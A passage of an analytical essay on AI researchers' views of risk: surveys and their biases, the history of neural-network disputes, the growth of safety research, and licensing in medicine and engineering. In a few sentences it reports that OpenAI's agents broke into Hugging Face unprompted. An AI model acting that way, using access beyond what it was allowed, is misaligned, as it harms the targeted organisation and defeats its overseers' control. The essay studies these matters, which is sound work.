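The extinction questions had a smaller problem of the same kind. In 2023 the median estimate of the probability that advances in AI would cause extinction or disempowerment was 5%. The median was 10% when AI Impacts asked specifically about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI systems. Losing control is only one way AI could cause these outcomes, so the second probability should not be higher than the first. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

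A 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which AI Impacts discusses, raises a more serious doubt. The team gave some people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to state the probability of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

AI Impacts replies that, as far as it knows, nobody has repeated this result. It also argues that a person who means one in a million would round to 0% or 1%, not 5%. The rounding argument is a good answer to the claim that researchers can't express small numbers, but it doesn't show that they had a definite probability in mind before they were asked.

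O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all. They say AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, asks questions that reveal very little about how diverse or uncertain their views are, and focuses on existential risk. Grace and colleagues partly agree with the first criticism, warning that AI experts may have no particular skill at forecasting. The criticism about diversity is weaker, because the answers range from 0% to 70%.

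Surveys that ask for a probability hide one common view, that nobody knows enough to give one. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts whether AI would cause humanity's downfall before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a Swedish university, put the risk at 60–80%, others thought it was low, and a third group said that too little was known to estimate it. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 96% of the people who saw a typical question answered it, so respondents who thought too little was known probably made up a number.

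These surveys are therefore poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but much more useful for rebutting the claim that nobody who works on AI takes the possibility seriously, which is one of the main uses Grace proposes for them.

### Who chooses to answer

Non-response bias arises when people who answer a survey have different opinions from those who don't. Researchers who worry about AI might be more likely to answer a survey about its future, which would make researchers overall look more worried than they are.

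AI Impacts took several steps to keep people's views on extinction from affecting who answered its 2023 survey. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people didn't know that the survey would ask about extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people left when they saw what it was about. Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction or disempowerment, the same as everyone else.

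This last result is good evidence that committed safety researchers didn't produce the 2023 median. It also means that many answers came from people who had barely considered the question, and an outsider looking for expert opinion might reasonably give those answers less weight. Even leaving them out would not make the field look less worried, because respondents who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or slightly higher probabilities.

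Other biases remain. Women were about two-thirds as likely to respond as the average researcher in 2023, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their underrepresentation made the field look slightly less worried. The overall response rate fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, which leaves more room for bias in the newer results.

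To estimate roughly how much response bias could matter, suppose that researchers who put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more were one and a half times as likely as the rest to respond in 2024. The median would then fall below 10%, but the true share of researchers who put the risk at 10% or more would still be about 41%, compared with 51% in the survey.

The effect can be much larger in a more strongly self-selected sample. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who came to a Harvard event on the subject and answered nearly the same question as AI Impacts' respondents. Before the event, their mean answer was 50.5%, and the median was between 40% and 60%.

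AI Impacts complains that the UCL team reported no attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias, didn't clearly explain how it chose participants, and excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues have since described their selection in detail. They say they analysed only completed surveys whose respondents had ticked a consent box, which may explain the exclusions. They concede that people interested in such questions were more likely to answer, but don't estimate how much this affected the results. The UCL team asked about values and public involvement as well as risk, so it is hard to guess which opinions its sample overrepresents.

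### Optimistic and worried

In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or matched its risks, and 9% thought that the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%. The 87% includes researchers who consider the risks as great as the benefits, so it doesn't mean that nearly all researchers are confident about AI.

Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists. As O'Donovan and colleagues summarise it, Bao's team grouped people by how they saw both the risks and the benefits of AI. The largest group of scientists, 40.9%, was ambivalent, expecting both to be high. Another 20.6% were positive and 9.5% were sceptical. Only 21.2% of the public was ambivalent, while 25.3% was sceptical. Scientists expect more from AI than the public does, but many of them also expect it to do serious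 harm.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked 475 people about the direction of the field. Most respondents (76%) thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. When asked to choose, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. This is weak evidence of caution, because few people would openly prefer an unacceptable balance. Doubts about scaling may explain some of the low concern about extinction, since people who think current methods won't lead to AGI have less reason to fear that it will arrive soon.

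### Who should answer for the harm

O'Donovan and colleagues found some evidence of what they call a division of moral labour, in which researchers are responsible for doing good research and society is responsible for what people do with the results. Nearly a quarter of the worries in their survey were about people using AI badly. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), the full report on the same survey, adds that researchers want the public involved when products are in use rather than when researchers decide what to build.

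Some of the NeurIPS authors who wrote about malicious users had much the same attitude. But worrying about misuse doesn't prove that a researcher rejects responsibility. Someone who fears that criminals will use AI may for that reason think that developers should build in better safeguards.

However, two-thirds of researchers in the UCL survey agreed that the "people who create AI systems" should answer for the effects of those systems. Only a quarter thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. A majority also thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities.

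The two-thirds figure is hard to interpret because "people who create AI systems" could mean researchers, engineers, executives or whole companies. A professor who publishes a new training method might strongly agree with the statement while thinking only of OpenAI. A survey question would be more informative if it described a particular harm and asked how much blame belongs to the researcher who published the method, the company that built the product, the manager who released it and the person who misused it.

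The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes three kinds of responsibility: an obligation to deal with a risk, the ability to do so, and a causal role in the harm. A junior researcher at a frontier lab may help cause a risk but lack the authority to reduce it. An executive may help cause the risk and also have that authority, while a government may have the authority and the obligation without having caused anything.

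The division of moral labour is easiest to defend for general tools. A mathematician who finds a faster way to train neural networks can't foresee most of its uses and has no control over them. The division is much harder to defend at a company that trains a model, sells access to it and can watch how customers use it, because the company controls both the research and much of the use.

Thinking of harm as something users do also works badly for some risks AI safety researchers study. If a system does harm that nobody asked for, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face, there is no malicious user to blame, and responsibility falls mainly on the people who built, tested and supervised the system. Researchers who think this way may therefore pay too little attention to the harm that is most clearly their own responsibility.

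### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how engineers and officials came to trust the accuracy of nuclear missiles. He noticed that the people who produced the technical knowledge knew its weaknesses and were often unsure about it. Managers and users who relied on the technology but hadn't done the measurements were more confident. People further away, including opponents, were less confident. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the research, the confident people in the middle form a dip, which MacKenzie called the certainty trough.

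O'Donovan and colleagues believe their survey supports a similar idea, that "distance lends enchantment". They argue that the researchers closest to AI are less certain about it than the powerful people who dominate public debate.

The survey shows that researchers hold a wide range of views, but not that they are uncertain. If half the field were sure of disaster and half were sure of safety, views would vary widely but nobody would be uncertain. To test MacKenzie's theory, the team would have needed to ask people at different distances from the technology how confident they were, including the executives and commentators it compares with researchers.

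The theory does fit some other evidence. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) surveys computer scientists, economists and others every month, and Portfolio reports that the median expert expected much less progress than the leaders of the frontier labs did. MacKenzie would expect those leaders to be confident, because they rely on the technology but mostly don't run the experiments themselves. But they also see unpublished results and have a financial interest in high expectations, and either could also explain the gap.

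It is also unclear who is closest to AI. A university researcher is much closer to a frontier model than a member of the public is, but may know it only through its maker's website. The people who train and test the model are closer still. If university researchers are one step removed from the technology, the theory is a reason to be careful with their confident statements too, whether they dismiss the dangers or warn of them.

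### Frontier labs and the events of 2026

Neither large survey provides much information about frontier lab staff. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably underrepresents them, because it took names from conferences where their employers publish less and less. In the UCL survey, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and the rest at companies of all kinds or in the public sector. Engineers who never publish appear in neither survey. The UCL survey was also available only in English, and just 8% of the respondents who named a country worked in China.

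Company researchers in the UCL survey were more likely than the other respondents to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%). Frontier lab staff may not think the same way, since someone who builds fraud detection software for a bank also counts as a company researcher.

Interviews with lab staff give a very different impression. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, has published conversations with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10% or more, a figure he called "ridiculously high", The Jerusalem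 Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports.

Palisade admits that its interviewees aren't representative. It found them through its own contacts, those who agreed to talk were mostly people with something to say, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews show that some well-informed insiders are extremely worried, but not how many of their colleagues agree.

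Both large surveys are also out of date. The researchers answered in 2024, long before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the companies paused some of their training, and Jacob Coxon resigned. These events may have made researchers more worried, though some may have been reassured because people discovered the break-ins and stopped them.

The news site Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI papers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026) apparently describes the same poll in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, and says that more than half wanted to slow or stop this development. 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI could become a major risk to humanity within five years,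 and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Still, 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good.

The Cybernews poll of 103 researchers is weak evidence that opinion has changed. Even if the sample had been random, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, so the 40% could easily match the 34% who preferred a slower pace in 2024. The questions also differed, and people may have been more willing to answer a poll about AI's dangers just after a month of headlines about them.

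AI Impacts could measure the change properly by putting its 2024 questions to a new sample and, ideally, to some of the original respondents. Frontier labs could also let an outside organisation survey their entire research staff. After the dismissals at OpenAI, employees would have good reason to answer frankly only if their managers could not see who said what.

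## When the field resists change and when it changes quickly

Surveys show what researchers think at one moment, but not how easily they change their minds. Critics often accuse machine learning researchers of resisting change, and history partly supports them. Researchers gave up on neural networks twice, and later adopted them almost everywhere within a few years. In 2017 they applauded a speech that compared their work to alchemy, and mostly carried on as before. For years they paid little attention to AI safety, which now accounts for about one in twelve papers at the three main conferences.

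### How the perceptron lost

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, developed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to classify simple images. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes the hardware version, which had 400 photoelectric cells and electric motors that adjusted the strength of its connections as it learned. The US Navy helped pay for it. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the finished machine would recognise its surroundings without human training.

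Rosenblatt's main opponents believed in symbolic AI, the view that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols according to explicit rules. Their best-known spokesman was Marvin Minsky of MIT, who had been at school with Rosenblatt and had built a neural network as a student. The two quarrelled at conferences for years. In the 1960s Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert set out to prove what perceptrons could not do, and in 1969 they published the results in the book *Perceptrons*.

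The simplest example of such a limit is the "exclusive or", a task in which a machine with two inputs should answer yes if exactly one is on and no otherwise. A single-layer perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. For it to answer yes when either input is on alone, each weight must be greater than *t*. For it to answer no when neither is on, *t* must be at least zero. The two weights together then exceed *t* as well, so a perceptron that gets these cases right will wrongly answer yes when both inputs are on, however it is trained.

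A network with another layer in between can solve the problem, but nobody at the time had a good way to train one. Minsky and Papert expected such networks to fail, but they called this an intuitive judgement and had no proof. David Block, who had worked with Rosenblatt, objected that they had treated a temporary step in the research as its final result.

Symbolic researchers also controlled most of the resources. According to Cardon and colleagues, a small group at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI research money that the Air Force and ARPA (now DARPA) granted between 1964 and 1974. The group also had access to scarce computers. For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), Olazaran interviewed people on both sides and some of their funders. A Navy official told him the Navy's research office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could offer hundreds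 of thousands or even millions. Rosenblatt never received funding on ARPA's scale. Papert later admitted that he and Minsky had acted partly out of hostility and partly because they thought neural networks were diverting funds and effort from better research.

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that people read the book *Perceptrons* as a verdict on the whole neural network approach because symbolic AI had become the established one. The book is usually said to have killed neural networks, but before it appeared, Rosenblatt had already failed to get larger grants and two other leading groups had left the field, one for signal filtering and the other for robotics. Rosenblatt had also openly published the perceptron's weaknesses, such as its inability to recognise that a square on the left of its visual field resembled one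 on the right, although he is popularly remembered for exaggerated claims.

Neural network researchers later told their own simplified version of the history. Papert (1988) complained that they had cast him in a romantic story rather like a fairy tale.

Olazaran follows a school of sociology which holds that technical superiority can't explain who wins a scientific dispute, because the dispute itself decides which side is superior. This rule helps guard against hindsight, but it also prevents him from concluding that the evidence mattered, as his own interviews suggest it did. All three leading groups had struggled to train networks with several layers. Marshall Yovits, who had supported Rosenblatt's work at the Navy, thought a larger machine would have been pointless with the hardware of the time. Funders therefore had a fairly good reason not to pay for bigger perceptrons, but not a good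 reason to dismiss neural networks altogether.

### The second rejection and the return

Neural network research continued on a small scale in the 1970s, mostly outside AI and with relatively strong groups in Europe. In the 1980s a technique called backpropagation made it practical to train networks with several layers. It works backwards from an error in the network's answer to calculate how much each connection contributed, then adjusts the connections to reduce the error. Some critics still thought little had changed. Tomaso Poggio, a vision researcher at MIT, joked that a virus infected brain scientists every 20 years and gave them uncritical enthusiasm for a new idea.

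Neural networks then lost support again, this time within machine learning. Cardon and colleagues write that from 1995 to 2007 conferences rejected papers on neural networks and institutional support became very rare. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio kept a small group going with Canadian funding. One computer vision researcher remembered that nobody in his lab wanted to have lunch with LeCun when he visited.

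Most researchers preferred support vector machines, a rival method that worked very well on small datasets and had a mathematical advantage in training. Training a system means searching for the settings that produce the smallest error. For a support vector machine, the errors form a convex shape, like a bowl, so a search that keeps going downhill will reach the lowest point. For a neural network, they form a landscape with many valleys, and the search may stop in one that isn't the deepest. Reviewers repeatedly objected that neural networks were not convex.

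LeCun replied that if a method worked without a theoretical guarantee, the theory was inadequate. In 2007, after the conference now called NeurIPS rejected the group's papers, the group held its own meeting at a Vancouver hotel and drove people there.

The dispute largely ended in October 2012, when a network from Hinton's group won the ImageNet contest by about ten percentage points, as the vision researcher remembered it. The researcher also recalled that the young man who presented the result didn't understand some of the audience's questions, so LeCun answered them. Fei-Fei Li, who had led the creation of ImageNet, asked LeCun whether the networks were fundamentally different from those he had invented in the 1980s, and he told her they were exactly the same.

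That was an exaggeration, because researchers had improved the networks in many ways. But data and computing power had changed far more. LeCun had used 9,298 handwritten digits in early work on recognising characters, while ImageNet now has 14 million images. By 2009 researchers could train a network on graphics cards up to 70 times faster than before. So the method that reviewers judged in the 1990s was often no better than its rival on the data then available. They were wrong to expect it to stay that way just because it came with no guarantee.

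This is largely the winners' account, since Cardon and colleagues interviewed three French researchers who had all taken part in the revival. The team's own citation data show neural networks overtaking symbolic AI in the mid-1990s, just as the supposed winter began. This suggests that the resistance was concentrated in a few prestigious communities while researchers elsewhere kept using neural networks, although the data don't compare neural networks with support vector machines.

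### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, received a NeurIPS test-of-time award for one of their papers. Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy, a collection of tricks that worked but that nobody understood. The audience applauded for 40 seconds, according to a *Science* article that Goldstein copied to a mailing list (*Completely OT*, 2018).

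In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the talk's message insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also thought the criticism was dangerous, because the same attitude had led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years. He said Rahimi should work on the theory of deep learning if he was unhappy with it.

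Rahimi and Recht were asking for less than LeCun feared. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht (2017) explained that they mainly wanted better experiments, not more theorems. Machine learning researchers too often tried things until a score improved, instead of changing one thing at a time to find causes, as a physicist would with a puzzling system. Recht said they were not asking the field to innovate more slowly, and he admitted that their joke about the "rigor police" had backfired and that one of their examples of an unstable training method was really a software bug.

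LeCun had reason to be suspicious, since reviewers had used the lack of a guarantee against him for years. But that doesn't answer Recht's point, because researchers can run an experiment that shows why a method works without abandoning the method. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares the situation with cryptography before researchers put it on a mathematical basis, when its practitioners also had methods they couldn't properly justify.

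The following spring, Rahimi and several colleagues presented specific proposals at ICLR. According to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, they wanted researchers to run ablations and basic sanity tests. Bownds (2018) quotes a news article that describes another proposal, "sliced analysis", which checks whether a system that improves in one area gets worse in another.

Part of this is now normal. Reviewers expect ablations, and the NeurIPS checklist includes questions about reproducibility. It is unclear how much the speech contributed to either change, because other researchers were making similar complaints, including Lipton and Steinhardt in July 2018. The larger request, for research that explains why methods work, had less success. Some papers still report gains smaller than the random variation between training runs.

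An ablation takes a few extra runs and makes a paper more likely to get past reviewers. Finding out why a method works may take months and produce no improvement, so researchers understandably accepted that part of the reform less readily.

### How safety became ordinary research

AI safety began at the edge of the field, with arguments about machines that didn't exist yet. Several developments then gave machine learning researchers problems they could work on.

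In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered adversarial examples, slightly altered images that fool a neural network. Researchers could study them on existing systems regardless of their views on superintelligence, and many did so for reasons unrelated to human extinction.

Learning from human feedback mattered even more, because it made products better. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, led by Paul Christiano, used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement hard to specify in code. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the clips people preferred. The robot then practised to increase its score.

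In the standard version of the method, the difference between two scores gives the probability that a person will prefer A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should therefore win about 73% of the time. The backflip took about 900 comparisons.

OpenAI later applied the same idea to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, although GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters. ChatGPT, which used a similar method, came out that November. Within a year or two, nearly every company with a chatbot had adopted some form of learning from feedback, a technique that safety researchers had developed to make AI follow people's wishes.

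In 2023 two of the field's most respected members publicly changed their minds. In March, Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May, Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Both then signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with them for their work on neural networks, still thought such fears were exaggerated.

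### Safety's share of papers

The best current estimate comes from *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, an analysis of all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 onwards. The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which has not yet taken place.

| Year | Share on safety | Papers on safety | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
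| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract as AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The boundaries are fuzzy. For example, a paper on why chatbots invent facts would probably count as truthfulness, though some readers would call it safety.

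The analysis gives no error rate for the model, but the model can't have mislabelled many ordinary papers as safety in 2019, when it gave only 0.3% of all papers that label. It may make more mistakes with recent papers, because ordinary research on language models now uses much of the vocabulary of safety research. Even if it wrongly labelled 2% of non-safety papers as safety in 2026, the true share would be about 6.5%, far above the 2022 share.

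ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* uses a broader definition of safety and estimates that it made up about 2% of all AI research between 2017 and 2022, or roughly 30,000 articles. This estimate covers far more publications than the conference analysis, and its main safety topics include algorithmic fairness and explainable AI, which the conference analysis puts in other classes.

Most of the growth comes from researchers outside the established safety community, as the subject has spread to ordinary university groups. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to one of the safety organisations or funders that the analysis tracked. In 2026, only 150 of 954 did. The analysis misses some links, but probably not enough to explain such a large fall in the share.

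These groups mostly study a few topics. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 are about interpretability and 457 are about alignment training, which includes learning from feedback. Only 34 are about scheming and deception, and nine are about control, which means preventing an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to. The analysis leaves out workshops, preprints and blog posts, where much of the work on such topics appears. Still, the field has been much quicker to accept safety topics when the research also helps people understand or improve current products.

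Governments have started to encourage safety research too. In May 2026 Singapore held its second international meeting on research priorities, which led to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). One of its aims is to attract enough investment for safety research to keep pace with AI's capabilities, so the organisers evidently think it hasn't grown enough so far.

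### Four explanations of resistance

Researchers may resist a change because they have good reasons to doubt it, because they would lose money or status, because it conflicts with their idea of what a good researcher does, or because they distrust the people who propose it. These motives are hard to observe directly, but each explanation predicts that the resistance will end differently.

| Explanation | Resistance should weaken when |
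|---|---|
| Reasoned disagreement | Better evidence appears |
| Career and financial interest | Jobs and funding move |
| Professional identity | The change no longer threatens skills that researchers are proud of, or newcomers replace them |
| Distrust of the messengers | Someone respected makes the same argument |

**Reasoned disagreement** fits the return of neural networks best. Vision researchers had spent about ten years refining methods that the 2012 result made obsolete, yet many switched within a few years. People who were merely stubborn would have held out longer. The explanation fits the 1960s less well, because critics then rejected untested multilayer networks based on a judgement about simpler ones. It partly fits safety, because the share of papers on the subject rose most sharply after language models had become much more capable, and Hinton gave the speed of progress as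 a reason for changing his mind.

**Career and financial interest** mattered in the perceptron dispute, as Papert admitted. It can also explain why safety research grew fastest where it was useful to companies. But interest alone can't explain why, before jobs in deep learning became plentiful, the vision researchers gave up expertise their careers depended on. It also doesn't explain why Hinton left a well-paid post, although he was 75 and could afford to. Money seems to have more effect on how long a minority can keep working on an unpopular idea than on who is persuaded by the results.

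**Professional identity** helps explain why some of these disputes were so bitter. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", later said he did so partly to get away from cybernetics, the earlier movement that produced neural networks. Symbolic researchers therefore had to reconsider their field's purpose as well as its methods. In 2012 some vision researchers were upset that a network could win when nobody could explain its reasoning. LeCun's reaction to the word "alchemy" also seems out of proportion to a request for simpler experiments. But the audience heard the same insult and applauded, so a threat to researchers' self-image doesn't always produce resistance.

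**Distrust of the messenger** could explain some of the resistance. The audience applauded Rahimi, but he was an insider collecting an award, and a philosopher who made the same speech would probably have been received less warmly. This explanation also fits the case of Rosenblatt, whose rivals resented his publicity. Many early advocates of AI safety had never published at a machine learning conference, so Hinton's and Bengio's support may have made the subject more respectable. However, their warnings came within months of ChatGPT's release, and annual counts of papers can't separate the effects of the two. Distrust doesn't explain every case. LeCun knew and respected both men and still disagreed, and in 2012 an unknown student persuaded a roomful of experts because his network had the best score.

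A simple experiment could provide better evidence for this last explanation. Someone could show researchers the same argument about AI risk, attribute it at random to Hinton, an unknown computer scientist or a philosopher, and compare their reactions. A large difference would suggest that many of them judge the argument by its source.

For now, reasoned disagreement is the best of the four explanations for why neural networks won when they did. The other three help explain why neural network researchers had such a hard time before then. It is harder to tell which explanation best fits the case of safety, because evidence, money and respected supporters all arrived at about the same time.

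### Methods spread faster than rules

Methods that raise scores seem to spread quickly, as deep learning and learning from human feedback did. Rules that slow down research seem to spread slowly. The alchemy dispute is one example, and the sharp fall in impact statements at NeurIPS once they became optional is another.

There are exceptions in both directions. Neural networks had useful results in the 1980s, but the field took more than 20 years to adopt them, so a good method can spread slowly until it outperforms the alternatives by a wide margin on a test that its opponents accept. Adversarial robustness became the largest safety topic of 2020 to 2022, even though making a network harder to fool often lowers its accuracy on normal images. Researchers could measure robustness with its own scores, improve them and publish the results. Interpretability has grown even more, though it has no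 agreed score.

Some rules have also spread quickly. While NeurIPS required impact statements, most authors wrote them, and compulsory reviewing spread almost as fast. In both cases the organisers controlled something authors needed and applied the rule to everyone at once.

A better account of the pattern would therefore focus on who bears the burden of a change and who benefits. A researcher who adopts a better training method benefits immediately, whatever anyone else does, but one who spends an extra three months checking a result may lose credit to a rival who publishes first, even if everyone would be better off with more careful papers. Changes like more careful checking need someone who can impose them on all competitors at once. Conferences have this power over authors, but nobody has it over the frontier labs, which have so far paused training only briefly and after accidents.

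The number of safety papers has grown rapidly, but this is weak evidence that researchers would also accept limits on what they build. Students and companies don't have to give anything up to do this work. A student who writes about interpretability gets a publication, and a company that makes its chatbot follow instructions more reliably gets a better product.

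## How medicine, engineering, biology and physics have regulated themselves

Researchers in other fields have also wanted limits that would work only if their rivals accepted them too. The state licenses doctors and engineers, the law protects pilots who admit mistakes, and biologists and physicists have tried to restrain one another by agreement. Some of these arrangements have lasted decades and others failed within weeks.

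### Medicine's safeguards came late

By 2019, companies, governments and other groups had published at least 84 sets of ethical principles for AI. Many resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics, under which doctors should respect patients' choices, do good, avoid harm and be fair. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) warns against taking comfort from this resemblance, because the medical principles rely on four things that AI development lacks.

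The first is that doctors and patients share the aim of getting the patient well. Doctors also have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the patient's interests first, whereas AI companies owe that kind of duty to their shareholders. Medicine also has a long history of working out what a good doctor does, and tested ways to apply principles to particular cases, such as ethics committees and precedents. Finally, patients can sue, and a medical board can take away a doctor's licence. The two main computing associations, the ACM and the IEEE, can only expel a member, who can carry on working.

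But medicine once lacked most of these things too. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, dealt only with professional conduct and took a paternalistic view of patients. Most American states had no lasting licensing laws until the last decades of the nineteenth century. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, which made consent a condition of human experiments, came from judges who had tried Nazi doctors. In Tuskegee, Alabama, US government researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for forty years, despite the medical profession's codes and its duty to patients. Congress passed a law on research ethics in 1974, two years after the press exposed the study.

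This history suggests that AI's shortcomings need not be permanent, but it also supports Mittelstadt's main point, since judges and legislators achieved much of what principles had failed to achieve. He cites a review of studies which found that a code of ethics affects behaviour only when an organisation builds it into its culture and enforces it. He suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems, starting with products such as face recognition for the police.

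A common aim is the hardest of the four to create by law, because an AI system may affect customers, bystanders and competitors who want different things. Medical research has the same problem, since the experimenter wants a result and the patient wants to recover. Lawmakers required researchers to obtain consent and submit their plans to a review board, but did not try to give researchers and patients a common aim. AI development is more like medical research than ordinary medical care, so it may not need a common aim either.

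### Who needs an engineering licence

Wyoming was the first American state to license engineers, and it did so because of inaccurate irrigation maps, not the disasters commonly said to have led states to require licenses. According to *Professional Regulation*, a history by the National Society of Professional Engineers, Clarence Johnston became Wyoming's state engineer in 1903 and found that untrained people were drawing the maps needed to claim water for irrigation. The maps were so inaccurate that his office struggled to manage the supply. Johnston and several colleagues wrote a bill that required engineers and land surveyors to register with a board of examiners, and the state passed it in 1907. *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States* (Luna, 2020) recounts that Johnston later reported that the maps had changed.

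Luna identifies only two states where a disaster prompted the law licensing engineers. California's St. Francis Dam collapsed in 1928, killing about 400 people, and a gas explosion at a school in New London, Texas, killed nearly 300 in 1937. Both states acted much faster than others, some of which had debated licensing for more than four years. But 40 states already licensed at least some engineers by the time of the Texas explosion, so disasters mainly sped up licensing in states that were late to adopt it.

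Not all engineers welcomed these laws. According to Todd (2017), many railway bridges and dams failed in the decades after the Civil War. Todd writes that prominent engineers wanted to keep unqualified people out of the profession but resisted legislation because it would involve politicians. Attitudes later changed, partly because a licence brought prestige. David Steinman, the bridge builder who founded NSPE in the 1930s, promoted licensing as the best way for engineers to improve their public standing.

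A state board can suspend or revoke a licence, so engineers who need one have a strong reason to follow the rules. But many don't need one, and about 28% of American engineers are licensed, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers. In 1965 Texas exempted employees of private industry from licensing, and the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors says industry was the main group asking for the exemption. It became important when the board began dealing with software.

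### The software exam that 81 people took

In June 1998 the Texas board voted to license software engineers, according to Communications of the ACM, the association's magazine. The board asked the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society to help with the exam. The ACM's council refused to support licensing in May 1999. A year later it withdrew from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee had become too involved in the Texas plan.

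The council gave its reasons in *Not Now, Not Like This*, published in Communications of the ACM. The ACM's advisers rejected Texas officials' claim that licences would protect the public. They said no exam could do this, because software had no equivalent of a building code and engineers did not even have the vocabulary to discuss whether a program was structurally sound. A licence would therefore give the public false confidence. The plan also covered only consultants, not the employees who built safety-critical systems at companies.

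The ACM also objected to the exam because software engineers could get a licence only as general professional engineers, so they would have to study subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics (*ACM's Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers*, Communications of the ACM, 2002). Some council members suspected that engineering bodies wanted the fees and control over a growing occupation. In Canada, engineers' associations had sued a university for offering a software engineering programme outside its engineering college.

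The objection to exempting employees is convincing. A law that regulates an outside adviser on a hospital's software but not the people who write it will probably do little for patients. The objection about certainty is weaker. The council's advisers asked whether a test could show that someone would never endanger the public, and no medical or engineering exam can show that. British doctors got their legal register before they had many effective treatments. Some of the ACM's own advisers hoped that licensing would help the field mature. In a letter to Communications of the ACM, a reader compared the ACM's withdrawal to a doctor refusing to help treat an unknown disease.

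Texas went ahead with licensing, but few software engineers took notice. Four years later, two critics of licensing with ties to Rice University in Houston wrote in Communications of the ACM that no student had asked them about it, and that it was "basically invisible" in the local software industry. A national exam began in 2013 and attracted 81 candidates in its first five sittings. In April 2017, 15 people took it for the first time, while 317 took the chemical engineering exam for the first time. NCEES, the council that ran the software exam, ended it after April 2019. The council's exam director told NSPE (2018) that it is hard to get people to sit an exam if state boards don't regulate the occupation.

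Mittelstadt's proposal to license developers of high-risk AI could fail in the same way if the law covered consultants but exempted staff at frontier labs, because it would leave out most of the people it is meant to regulate.

### Why pilots report their mistakes

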